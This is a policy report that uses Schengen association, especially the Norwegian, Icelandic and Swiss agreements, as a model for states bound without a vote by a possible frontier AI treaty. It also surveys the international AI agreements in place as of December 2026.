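# Schengen association as a model for states without a vote in a frontier AI agreement

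## What Schengen association is and what a frontier AI agreement would be

The Schengen area is a group of 29 European states that have ended routine checks at the borders between them. A traveller who lands in Lisbon can go on to Warsaw by road without showing a passport again. Twenty-five of these states belong to the European Union (EU). The other four, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, take part under treaties with the EU called association agreements. These treaties commit them to apply the EU's border rules, including any the EU adopts later, but give them no vote on those rules.

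States could end up in much the same position under an agreement on advanced AI. A handful of countries build the most capable systems. If those countries agreed on limits, they would need other states to follow them too, but might well prefer not to share the decisions. Sovereign states have lived under this kind of arrangement through Schengen association since 2001, when Norway and Iceland dropped their border checks with the rest of the area.

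### The rules behind the open borders

About 450 million people live in the Schengen area. Its rules, known as the Schengen acquis, cover open internal borders, checks at the external border, visas, police cooperation and shared databases. "Acquis" is French for "what has been acquired" and is the EU's usual word for the law that a newcomer has to accept.

Most of that list is connected to internal borders because each state now depends on the others' checks. Once France stops checking people who arrive from Italy, it relies on whatever check Italy made when they landed from Tunis. A visa that one consulate issues carelessly is generally valid in all 29 states, and the Schengen states issued about 9.7 million visas in 2024. So the states apply one visa policy and one set of checks at the outer border, and their police share alerts about wanted people through a common database.

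The acquis also keeps growing. In 2025 the EU launched the Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps with fingerprints and facial images for visitors from outside the area. From 2027 the EU plans to require visitors who don't need a visa to get clearance before they travel. Neither system existed when Norway and Iceland signed up in 1999. An associated state therefore agrees less to a fixed set of rules than to a process that produces new ones.

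### From a treaty between governments to EU law

Schengen began outside the EU. In 1985 the ten members of the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, could not agree on abolishing border checks, partly because they disagreed about whether the Communities had the power to do it. Five of them, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany, went ahead alone and signed the Schengen Agreement on 14 June 1985 near the Luxembourg village of Schengen. The Schengen Convention of 1990 added the rules for putting the agreement into practice, including a common visa policy, and the first states lifted their checks on 26 March 1995.

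In those years Schengen was an ordinary treaty. The parties could amend it only under its own terms, and they ran it through their own executive committee.

The Nordic countries then raised the problem of non-members. They had allowed free movement among themselves since 1954, and three of them, Denmark, Sweden and Finland, were EU members that wanted to join Schengen. If only those three had joined, the area's outer border would have run between Sweden and Norway. The convention admitted only members of the Communities, so in December 1996 Norway and Iceland signed an association agreement with the Schengen states instead. That agreement never came into force because the Treaty of Amsterdam, which EU governments signed in 1997 and which took effect in 1999, turned the Schengen rules into EU law. Norway and Iceland then negotiated a new agreement with the EU and signed it in May 1999. Switzerland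 followed with an agreement in 2004 and Liechtenstein in 2008.

The Amsterdam treaty changed a good deal for non-members such as Norway. The European Commission, the EU's executive, now proposes new Schengen rules, and the Council, where the member governments sit, and the European Parliament adopt them by majority vote. Norway has no seat in either body. Most EU members in the area kept their votes, though a majority can now outvote any one of them. Denmark is the exception because, under a protocol to the Amsterdam treaty, it takes no part when the Council adopts a new Schengen measure and decides within six months afterwards whether to apply it in Danish law.

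### Members, associated states and outsiders

Norway is engaged in rule-taking, which means it must apply rules that others adopt by a vote in which it has no part. This differs from being outvoted, as Hungary might be in the Council. Hungary must still apply the result, but it took part in the negotiations with a vote to trade, and it can look for allies next time.

Ministers and officials from an associated state discuss draft Schengen measures with EU governments and the Commission in a body called the Mixed Committee before the EU adopts them. This is called decision-shaping, which means the state has the right to be consulted, speak and make suggestions while a rule is being prepared, but has no vote on it. Once the EU has adopted a measure, the associated state can either accept it or risk losing its whole association agreement.

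An outsider has neither a vote nor a seat, but the rules may still affect it. Britain, for example, never joined the Schengen area. Its government has no formal part in preparing the rules that limit British visitors to 90 days in any 180 and now require border guards to take their fingerprints.

Association is often summarized as a choice between agreeing and leaving, which is about right for the four states' formal powers after the EU has voted. How much influence they have also depends on what they achieve in the talks before the vote, which is an empirical question.

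### What a frontier AI agreement would regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines it purely by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, and notes that the boundary shifts as technology progresses. That definition is sensible for analysts, but a treaty needs something inspectors can count, so proposals usually use one of three things.

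- Training runs. A model acquires its abilities in a long computation over large amounts of data. The size of that computation is measurable in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and a treaty can forbid runs above a given total or require permission for them.
- Chips. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised processors, which few companies can make. A treaty can count them, often in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), and say where they may go.
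- Research. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a cap on training runs loosens by itself as methods improve. Some proposals would therefore restrict the research too, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

Any number written into such a treaty would go out of date. Some body would have to revise it, perhaps every year, and member states would be accepting those revisions in advance. Schengen is worth studying here for this reason. A treaty with fixed terms poses little problem of rule-taking, because each state reads the terms before it signs.

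In this report, a "frontier AI agreement" is a treaty between states that limits or supervises the development of frontier AI systems. Such a treaty is one of several proposed forms of international cooperation on AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Their suggested tasks include building scientific consensus, conducting joint research, sharing benefits and enforcing restrictions. Of these, only enforcing restrictions would bind a state to something it might badly want to refuse.

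Such proposals often leave the decisions to a few states, partly because the agreement depends on their support. A cap on training would achieve little if the United States or China rejected it, whatever other governments thought. Small groups also decide faster, and a state with leading AI companies is unlikely to let a majority of states that have none vote on what those companies may build. The agreement still needs to cover the other states, for a reason similar to the one behind Schengen's outer border, because a cap in one country achieves little if a developer can rent a data centre in the next. Such proposals therefore often seek to bind many states while consulting few of them, and one published draft would have the United States and China govern. A state bound by such a treaty without a seat in the deciding body would be a non-voting party.

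UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised an obvious objection at a Shanghai conference in July 2026: "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In practice, however, Natorski finds that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant international work on AI.

### International AI agreements in early December 2026

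No binding international agreement limiting frontier AI was in force at the start of December 2026. There were two signed treaties about AI in general, voluntary promises by companies, and a proposal.

The older treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and all four Schengen associates. As of late October 2026, only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and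 the EU is not a member state. The convention would bind those who ratify it, but would require little of them concerning frontier developers. Under Article 3, in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, a state must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for private companies it need only "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will also apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors.

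The negotiations over that treaty show that a state can have a lot of influence without a vote. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs them, largely from interviews. The 46 member states, including Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, had voting rights, while the United States was an observer without a vote. Yet the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks and shaped the key provisions. American officials pushed to confine the treaty to public uses of AI, and European negotiators accepted a looser text to get a treaty with global reach. The American case does not transfer easily to a small associated state. The United States had leverage because the others wanted its signature and it could decline to sign, whereas Norway has already signed its Schengen agreement and cannot withhold its signature in the same way.

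China's project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) records 29 signatory states on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it in an order published on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

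WAICO is set up as a cooperation body. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, lists among its functions capacity building, the alignment of technical standards and "governance rules", and support for open-source development, all of it civilian. The list includes no cap on training, although Magliveras thinks the organisation could in time produce binding rules. Every member sits in the Council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership makes a quorum, so if all 38 founders ratified, 26 would be enough for a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision. Members could therefore be outvoted, but each would have a vote. Because the agreement needs few ratifications to start, early ratifiers can also settle the financial regulations and the scale of contributions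 before most of the others join.

The two treaties also differ over whom they let in. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the entry criteria of 15 AI instruments. They classed the Council of Europe convention as open to states that share certain values and WAICO as open to any sovereign state. Their June analysis relied on China's stated plans, but the signed agreement supports it. The agreement sets no entry criteria, and WAICO's Council approves applications. Georgia has signed both treaties. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led AI initiative. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, it wants technology from both China and the United States and "a say in the rules".

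The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, not an agreement between states. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Other governments have no part in the Accord, though their citizens use these companies' products.

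Britain's Manchester Compact has no parties yet. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed it on 30 November 2026 in a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes none of the four Schengen associates as members.

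### Five questions for every case

These agreements are so different that they are hard to compare as wholes. It is easier to ask the same questions about each of them and about Schengen.

- Who writes the rules, and by what kind of vote?
- How is a state admitted? The Schengen states inspect a newcomer's borders before they open their own, a procedure called Schengen evaluation. An equivalent for AI would find many states unready. Qiao and colleagues looked at 24 countries and found most of them weaker in safety testing and in verifying compliance than in setting up institutions.
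- What may a state without a vote say while others are preparing a rule, and how early does it get to say it?
- What happens if it refuses a rule? The answer could be a fine, a negotiation, the loss of one benefit or the end of the whole agreement.
- What happens if it leaves? The exit cost is everything a state loses by going, including what other states may do to it afterwards. WAICO asks for a year's notice and payment of any contributions owed. Under a treaty that controlled the supply of chips, the notice period would probably be the least of a departing state's worries.

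## Norway and Iceland: the 1999 association agreement

Norway and Iceland joined Schengen largely to keep the open borders they already had. In 1952 Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland stopped requiring passports from each other's citizens. In 1957 they signed a convention that ended checks on everyone else at the borders between them, and Iceland joined in the 1960s. In this Nordic Passport Union, as in Schengen, each state checked arrivals from outside on behalf of the others. Each state also turned away people whom another Nordic state had refused, and took back anyone it should have stopped at its own border.

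EU membership then divided the group. Denmark joined the European Communities in 1973, and Sweden and Finland joined the EU in 1995. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972 and 1994, and Iceland had not applied. Once the three Nordic members decided to enter Schengen, Sweden faced having to guard its roughly 1,600-kilometre land border with Norway, which people had crossed freely for decades.

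The three members could have stayed out of Schengen for Norway's sake or accepted the new border, but bringing in the two outsiders suited them better. Norway and Iceland therefore had three allies among the states they were negotiating with, each with its own reasons to want a deal, which probably helps explain how good a seat they got.

### From thirteen governments to the EU

Norway and Iceland signed an association agreement, known as the Luxembourg agreement, in December 1996 with 13 EU states that were in Schengen or joining it. The agreement never came into force, but Norway and Iceland took part in Schengen discussions from the day they signed it. A protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam then provided for a new agreement based on the 1996 one, and the two states signed it in Brussels on 18 May 1999.

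The new agreement, which the Council of the European Union (1999) concluded for the EU, has 18 articles and is still in force. Its preamble restates the aim of the Luxembourg deal, to preserve the Nordic arrangement, and commits the parties to involving Norway and Iceland in discussions at all levels. It also states that developing the Schengen rules "has become a matter for the European Union".

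### Articles 2 to 6: a duty to apply rules and a right to discuss them

Article 2 obliges Norway and Iceland to apply the Schengen acquis as it stood in 1999. Two annexes list its provisions, with a few omissions such as those on baggage checks. Article 2 also obliges the two states to accept and apply later EU measures that amend or build on the listed provisions.

That second duty covers only measures that have gone through the agreement's own procedures, so the EU cannot hold Norway to a measure it prepared without consulting Norway. Both sides therefore need to know early whether a proposal is "Schengen-relevant", meaning it changes or builds on the acquis. The Commission assesses this when it drafts the proposal.

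According to the Norwegian Government's white paper *Norway’s options within the framework of its agreements with the EU*, disagreements over what falls within Schengen have mostly arisen because Norway wanted to take part in an area of cooperation that the Commission or some member states considered outside the agreement, rather than because Norway wanted to avoid an awkward proposal. The usual solution has been a separate treaty. In some cases the EU has defined Schengen relevance more narrowly than Norway has, which spares Norway a duty but also excludes its officials from the discussions.

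Article 3 of the agreement sets up a Mixed Committee, which meets at the level of experts, senior officials or ministers. An EU representative always chairs the expert meetings. At the two higher levels, the chair alternates every six months between the EU and an associated state. A Norwegian minister can thus chair a discussion of EU law among EU ministers, but chairing gives no power over the outcome because the committee does not adopt Schengen measures.

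Article 4 sets out what Norway and Iceland may do in the Mixed Committee. Their ministers can explain the problems a measure causes them and speak on any question about the development of rules that concern them. Their governments can also make suggestions, which the Commission or any member state "may consider" turning into a proposal. The committee has to make sure their concerns receive due consideration, but nobody has to give them a reasoned answer or delay a vote until they are satisfied.

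Article 5 adds a right to information about relevant measures under preparation in the Council. Article 6 applies earliest in the process, when the Commission is drafting legislation in the field. The Commission must then informally seek advice from Norwegian and Icelandic experts in the same way as it does from member states' experts. The word "informally" makes this duty hard to enforce, but the requirement of equal treatment lets Norway object if Danish and Swedish experts saw a draft and its own did not.

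In practice the Mixed Committee is less of a separate institution than its name suggests. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2009), it meets in the form of Council working groups, enlarged by representatives of the associated states. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) lists a single meeting in Brussels on 3 July 2026 under two names, "Working Party for Schengen Matters" and "Mixed Committee". The agenda includes presentations on best practice in internal security by both Croatia, which has a vote, and Switzerland, which does not.

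The Norwegian government argues in its white paper that having a vote matters less than being able to persuade other countries with good arguments. It says the best time to do this is in the working groups just after the Commission has made a proposal, when expertise counts most and Norway has the same opportunities as EU members. The government has an interest in defending its own policy, and whether it is right depends on what happens to actual proposals, such as the EU's 2017 directive on firearms. The 1999 agreement also has a gap, because its rights of participation cover only the Council and the Commission. The European Parliament has since become an equal lawmaker in this field, but Norway and Iceland have no place there under the agreement and have to lobby it from outside.

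### Article 8: thirty days to accept, and automatic termination

Article 8 reserves the adoption of new measures to the EU institutions. What follows is a timetable.

1. The EU adopts a measure, and the Council notifies Norway and Iceland immediately.
2. Each state decides "independently" whether to accept it, and announces the decision within 30 days of adoption.
3. If a state's constitution requires a further step, typically a vote in parliament, its government declares this in the same announcement. Norway then has six months from the Council's notification to complete the step. Iceland has no fixed period, but must report completion at least four weeks before the measure takes effect there.
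4. The measure takes effect on the same day for the EU members and the associated states, unless it provides otherwise. In setting that day the EU must take account of the time that Norway and Iceland have indicated in the Mixed Committee that they need.

Even during its six months, Norway must apply the measure provisionally, "where possible", from the date it takes effect, even if the Storting, Norway's parliament, has not yet consented. The Storting may therefore be voting on a rule that border guards already follow.

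The article ends with an automatic termination clause. If Norway refuses a measure, the agreement counts as terminated for Norway unless the Mixed Committee decides otherwise within 90 days, and the termination takes effect three months after that. The same happens if Norway misses a deadline or fails to provide for provisional application. Either country's association would continue if the other's ended.

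Much of the clause's force comes from making termination the default. If Norway refuses a measure, the agreement ends if the EU does not agree to keep it in force, and Article 8 sets no voting rule for that decision. The EU does not have to vote to expel Norway, or even agree that the refusal is serious. Article 8 also treats all measures alike, so refusing to recognise a new visa format would start the same countdown to termination as refusing to check the external border at all.

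Refusal has much milder consequences under the EEA agreement, which brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's single market. If the parties cannot agree within six months on incorporating a new EU act, only "the affected part" of the relevant annex is suspended, unless they agree otherwise. The EU had started this procedure twice by the time of the Norwegian white paper, against Liechtenstein in 2002 over money laundering rules and against Iceland and Liechtenstein in 2007 over the free movement of persons. In both cases, the states ended up adopting the legislation.

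A decent argument for being stricter in Schengen is that the states depend on each other's border checks, so one state's refusal weakens the system for everyone in a way that refusing a postal regulation does not. This justifies a strong response to a refusal that leaves a gap in the outer border. It is a weaker justification for ending the whole association over a minor technical measure, and the 90 days in the Mixed Committee are the only protection against that.

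### Whether either state has ever refused

Neither Norway nor Iceland appears ever to have refused a Schengen measure. If either has, the refusal did not end its association, since the agreement remains in force and the Mixed Committee was still meeting with both states in July 2026.

Norway's record under the EEA agreement is better documented. According to the EEA Review Committee's *Outside and Inside* (2012), Norway had taken over more than 6,000 EU acts through that agreement by the end of 2011. There had been proposals to use the right of reservation, the EEA version of refusal, for only 17 of them, and Norway had never used it. It came closest in 2011, when the government announced that it would not take over a directive on postal services, but a new government dropped the objection in 2013. These figures do not count Schengen measures. But refusing an EEA act has much milder consequences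 than refusing a Schengen one, so if Norway had never used the EEA right in nearly two decades, it is no surprise that it did not refuse a Schengen act either.

The absence of refusals is harder to interpret. Norway may accept rules it dislikes because it fears the termination clause. A second explanation is that Norwegian politicians mostly like the rules, or get the worst parts removed beforehand. The committee found some support for this second explanation. Between 1992 and 2011 the Storting voted on 287 EU agreements and acts that imposed significant new obligations, and it approved 265 of them unanimously. Members who privately resented a rule but saw no way out might also have voted for it, but one would then expect more protest votes from opposition parties, which could have cast them without risk.

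### Articles 9 to 11: when courts or authorities disagree

Norway and Iceland do not fall under the EU's Court of Justice in the way member states do, so they could apply the same Schengen rules differently. The agreement therefore requires the Mixed Committee to keep the case law on both sides under review. The two states report every year on how their authorities and courts have applied the rules. They may also submit written observations to the Court of Justice when a court in a member state asks it to interpret a Schengen provision, which gives them some input into the case law.

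If the Mixed Committee is presented with a substantial difference in case law or application and does not restore uniformity within two months, the matter becomes a formal dispute. Ministers then have 90 days to settle it, and a further 30 if they fail. If there is still no settlement, the agreement terminates for the state concerned six months later. The agreement provides for no arbitrator and no fines. In principle, a judgment by Norway's Supreme Court on the meaning of a visa rule could end Norway's association, even if neither the government nor the Storting had refused anything.

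### Article 12: who pays for what

The agreement divides costs into two kinds and shares each differently. For the administrative costs of running the cooperation in Brussels, Norway pays 4.995% and Iceland 0.1% of an annual base of 300 million Belgian francs (about €7.44 million at the fixed rate of 40.3399 francs to the euro). The base rises with EU inflation.

- Norway: 4.995% of 300 million francs is 14,985,000 francs, or about €371,000 a year.
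- Iceland: 0.1% of 300 million francs is 300,000 francs, or about €7,400 a year.

Norway and Iceland each pay a percentage of operational costs, such as those of shared databases, equal to the state's gross national product (GNP) divided by the combined GNP of all participating states. A state with 2% of the combined GNP would owe €2 million towards a system costing €100 million, more than five times Norway's original administrative payment. Administrative payments are a fixed percentage of a modest sum, but operational payments grow whenever the EU builds something new, and Norway and Iceland have no vote on what it builds.

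In return for their payments, the two states receive, under the same article, the documents that the Commission and the Council draw up in connection with the agreement. They may also ask for interpretation at meetings into an official EU language of their choice. If they want Norwegian or Icelandic, they pay for it themselves.

### Articles 13, 16 and 17: leaving

Norway or Iceland can denounce the agreement at any time, without giving a reason, and the denunciation takes effect six months after notification. The EU can denounce it too, but only by a unanimous decision of the Council members that represent Schengen states. This makes deliberate expulsion difficult, because Sweden or Denmark alone could block it. Norway is therefore quite safe from expulsion for political reasons, but much less safe if it refuses a rule, because the automatic termination clause requires no such vote.

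The parties are supposed to agree on the consequences of a departure. If they cannot, the Council decides on the necessary measures, which bind the departing state only if it accepts them. Article 13 also separates the Schengen agreement from other treaties, so if Norway left Schengen, it would remain in the EEA and keep its access to the single market. This limits the legal damage of leaving, but the EU could still be less accommodating in later negotiations on other subjects.

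### Article 15: the admission test

Signing the agreement did not open any borders, because Article 15 separates the agreement's entry into force from the date on which the Schengen rules take effect. Under Article 15(4), the Council members representing the Schengen states had to set the latter date by a separate, unanimous decision after consultations in the Mixed Committee. They first had to satisfy themselves that Norway and Iceland had met the preconditions for applying the rules and that "controls at their external borders are effective".

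Under this wording, a state must do more than change its law. It can pass the necessary statutes and still have an airport where passengers from outside the area leave through the domestic exit. In a Schengen evaluation, inspectors therefore visit airports, seaports, consulates and police offices to see whether the checks work.

Norway and Iceland could take part in discussions long before they passed the test, because the articles on the Mixed Committee applied provisionally from the day of signature. The agreement entered into force in June 2000. In December 2000 the Council set the date for the rules to take effect, and they did so in Norway, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland on 25 March 2001, 22 months after signature. Because all five were admitted on the same day, no new border appeared inside the Nordic area.

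Unanimity gives each existing member a veto over newcomers, even those that meet the technical requirements, and a member can use it for reasons that have little to do with border checks. Norway and Iceland had no trouble of this kind, but Romania and Bulgaria did, even though they were EU members with votes of their own. The Commission considered both ready in 2011, yet checks at their land borders did not end until 2025, partly because Austria was unhappy about irregular migration.

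Inspections continue after admission. Under rules that the EU adopted in 2022, each Schengen state undergoes a periodic evaluation once every seven-year cycle. There are also visits at short notice and thematic evaluations, which examine one issue across several states. The associated states are evaluated as EU members are, and they also discuss the programme in the Mixed Committee, whose July 2026 agenda included a Commission update on current and planned evaluations. A poor result does not by itself trigger termination under the 1999 agreement. However, if a state left a serious failing uncorrected, another party could bring the matter before the Mixed Committee as a substantial difference in application, which could lead to the dispute procedure.

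### The 2012 arrangement on Commission committees

The 1999 agreement dealt mainly with legislation that goes through the Council. But many Schengen rules are detailed measures, such as the technical specifications of a database, that the Commission adopts to implement existing laws. Committees of national officials examine the drafts and vote on them. Norway and Iceland attended these committees as observers under a 1999 exchange of letters, and Switzerland and Liechtenstein later attended on similar terms, but nobody had written down detailed rules for their participation.

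Negotiating and concluding the arrangement took almost six years. The Council authorised negotiations in May 2006, but they began only in October 2008, because Norway did not have its negotiating mandate until 2008 and Switzerland wanted its own association agreement in force first. The parties initialled a text in June 2009. According to the European Parliament's *EC/Iceland/Liechtenstein/Norway/Switzerland arrangement* (2012), they signed it in September 2011, and the Council concluded it on 13 March 2012.

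Under the draft text attached to the Commission's proposal, the four states receive the agenda and draft measures at the same time as EU members. They can explain their problems, comment on drafts and make suggestions. They may not vote, and they "shall withdraw when the Committee moves to a vote". They therefore hear the arguments but miss any bargaining after the chair calls the vote. After a measure is adopted, each state again has 30 days to accept it, and its own association agreement sets the consequences of refusing. Refusing a committee's technical measure can therefore trigger the automatic termination clause, just as refusing a major regulation can.

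The cost is small. Each state pays part of an annual €500,000, in proportion to its share of all participating states' combined GDP, and its officials pay for their own travel.

A joint declaration attached to the arrangement provides that the association is not a legal or political precedent for any other field of cooperation between the EU and these four countries. The EU evidently did not want Norway to use its seat in the committees on visas to argue for one in those on banking or fisheries. The declaration covers only the EU's dealings with the four, so other governments could still copy the design for a treaty on something else, such as AI. But it suggests that the EU saw the seat as an exception it had made for open borders, and as something others would want.

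### The democratic objection

In January 2010 the Norwegian government appointed twelve experts, most of them academics, to review Norway's agreements with the EU. Their 900-page report, NOU 2012:2, came out two years later. The committee thought the agreements had worked far better than many people expected, and that their problems were greater in principle than in practice. It considered the most problematic aspect to be that Norway is in practice bound to adopt EU rules in a broad range of fields without voting rights.

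The committee complained that Norway has no representatives in the processes that produce these rules and no significant influence on them. It also said that association dampens political debate at home and makes it difficult to hold the government to account for its European policy. The committee called this democratic deficit "the price Norway pays" for the benefits of integration without membership, and judged that the deficit had grown over twenty years.

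The committee's verdict on influence conflicts with the government's claim, in its white paper, that good arguments count for more than votes. This is partly because the committee assessed all of Norway's agreements together, and the EEA agreement is by far the largest. Norway's formal procedures under the EEA agreement start only after the EU has adopted an act, whereas under Schengen, Norwegian officials sit in the Council's working groups while the text is still open. The verdict may well be fair for the agreements as a whole but too harsh for Schengen, though taking part in the discussions does not prove that Norway has influence.

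The political scientists Erik Oddvar Eriksen and John Erik Fossum take the objection further in *The European Union's Non-Members* (2015). Their standard is self-government, meaning that citizens can regard themselves as making the laws they live under. Norwegians cannot do so when nobody represents them in the institutions that make those laws. On this view, it does not help much that the rules may be good or that Norway's parliament approved the treaty. Eriksen and Fossum regard the relationship as a form of hegemony, even though Norway entered it willingly.

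The usual reply is that Norway chose association and can end it. The review committee described Norway's close ties with the EU as a deliberate policy that a broad majority in the Storting had wanted. The EEA agreement is the first choice of few parties and the second choice of most, but all of them can accept it. Norway could apply for EU membership if it wanted a vote, or give six months' notice if it wanted to be free of the Schengen rules. It keeps declining to do either, so it is hardly a victim of the EU.

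This reply convincingly rebuts the idea that the EU imposes its rules on an unwilling Norway. But in 1999 the Storting consented to a procedure, and nobody could know then what rules would come out of it. The committee also found few other areas of Norwegian democracy where "so many know so little about so much", and consent means less if people do not know what they are consenting to.

The right to leave also gives voters little control over any single rule. A Norwegian who objects to fingerprinting visitors can vote against the Norwegian government, but it had no vote on the matter, and the ministers who voted on it answer to electorates in other countries. The objection to association therefore survives in a narrower form. Association is legitimate because the country chose it, but Norwegians cannot remove from office the people responsible for a particular Schengen rule.

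### Iceland's referendum of August 2026

Icelanders recently had a chance to move towards joining the EU, which would give their country a vote there. Iceland applied for membership in 2009, after its banks collapsed, and a Eurosceptic government suspended the talks in 2013. On 6 March 2026 a new government called a referendum on resuming them (Agence Europe, *Referendum on resumption of accession negotiations will be held on 29 August*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026), the government had planned the referendum for 2027 but brought it forward after President Trump mistakenly named Iceland four times while talking about his designs on Greenland.

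The National Electoral Commission's *Results of counting in the referendum held 29 August 2026* (2026) gives 118,040 votes (52.8%) against resuming EU accession talks and 105,339 (47.2%) in favour, on a turnout of 82.6%. The referendum was advisory, but two days later the prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, promised to respect it. The government will not reopen negotiations during its term, according to Iceland Review's *Government Confirms Iceland Will Not Restart EU Accession Talks* (2026). Iceland's place in Schengen and the EEA is unchanged.

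Mendez Pinedo (2026), in *Iceland and EU Accession Referendum*, interprets the result as an embrace of a status quo that works well. The campaign partly supports this reading. ABC News reported that opponents argued Iceland already had the benefits of the single market and Schengen without the loss of sovereignty that full membership entails. They also argued that Iceland would have little influence in a large European Parliament. They were right that it would have few seats, since the smallest EU members each hold six of the 720. However, each member government also has a seat in the Council, where ministers can trade support.

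Still, the ballot paper did not mention Schengen, and voters were not being asked whether they wanted a vote on the rules they follow. Fishing was a central issue for the No side, while supporters talked about inflation, interest rates and protection from the United States. A fisherman who wanted to keep EU boats out of Icelandic waters could vote No without having a view on who should write the visa rules. The result shows that many Icelanders find association tolerable compared with what they think they would lose by joining the EU. They could make that comparison because the EU had left membership open to them. The leading powers in an AI agreement might not do the same for a non-voting party.

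The status of Iceland's 2009 EU application is still unresolved. According to Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against resuming EU accession talks* (2026), which cites Icelandic parliamentary documents, the Commission has maintained that Iceland never formally withdrew it. The government now plans to discuss the matter with the parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee.

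## Switzerland: more than 460 EU measures and a right to hold referendums

Swiss voters rejected the EEA in December 1992, with 50.3% against, and Switzerland has dealt with the EU through separate treaties ever since. When it asked to join Schengen, the EU offered the Norwegian model. Switzerland could not keep to Norway's six-month timetable, which would hardly cover the parliamentary stage, and a referendum can follow. The country votes on a measure if 50,000 voters or eight cantons (the states of the Swiss federation) request it within 100 days of the measure's publication (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026).

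The EU's negotiating instructions of June 2002 required Switzerland to accept the acquis and its later development "without exception and derogation", according to the European Commission's 2004 proposal to sign the agreement. Switzerland still obtained one exception and a longer timetable.

### Article 7: up to two years for a referendum

The *Agreement between the European Union, the European Community and the Swiss Confederation* (EUR-Lex, 2008) mostly repeats the Norwegian agreement, including the Mixed Committee and the automatic termination clause. The main differences are in Article 7.

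Switzerland has the same 30 days as Norway to reply, and says in its reply whether parliament or the voters may still have to approve the measure. Under Article 7(2)(b), if nobody collects the signatures for a referendum, Switzerland confirms its acceptance as soon as the period for requesting one has expired. If there is a vote, it has at most two years to do so from the date the Council notified it of the measure.

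Meanwhile Switzerland, like Norway, must apply the measure provisionally where possible. If it cannot, and this disrupts Schengen cooperation, the Mixed Committee examines the situation and the EU may take "proportionate, appropriate measures" against Switzerland. The agreement has no such intermediate step if Switzerland refuses the measure or misses the deadline. Either triggers the termination clause, as it does for Norway.

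The Commission was willing to wait two years partly because it expected such waits to be rare. Switzerland had told it that only 5% of the Schengen measures adopted since 1999 could have led to a referendum. Switzerland also promised to speed up its procedures whenever someone requested a referendum.

The exception concerns tax, and Switzerland wanted it to protect banking secrecy. Under Article 7(5), if a future EU measure forces states to help each other with searches and seizures in direct tax cases, Switzerland may refuse to apply it to offences that carry no prison sentence under Swiss law. Such a refusal does not terminate the agreement. According to the European Commission, the EU granted the exception as part of what it gave in return for a treaty with Switzerland on taxing savings, without which the EU's own savings tax directive could not take effect. Norway and Iceland had no comparable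 leverage in 1999. An associated state can apparently get a permanent exemption from a particular rule, but it helps to ask before signing and to control something the EU needs in another field.

The EU also tied Schengen to the Dublin system, which determines which state must examine an asylum application. Switzerland has separate agreements on Schengen and Dublin, and if one ends, so does the other. If Switzerland refused a rule about passports, it could therefore lose the right to send asylum seekers back to the EU country responsible for them.

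### From signature in 2004 to open borders in 2008

Switzerland signed both agreements on 26 October 2004. Opponents, led by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, collected enough signatures for a referendum, and on 5 June 2005 voters approved the agreements with 54.6% in favour. This partly answers the democratic objection that Norwegian critics raise. In Norway only parliament consented to the procedure for taking over later rules, whereas Swiss voters approved it, including its termination clause, although they could not know what the later rules would be.

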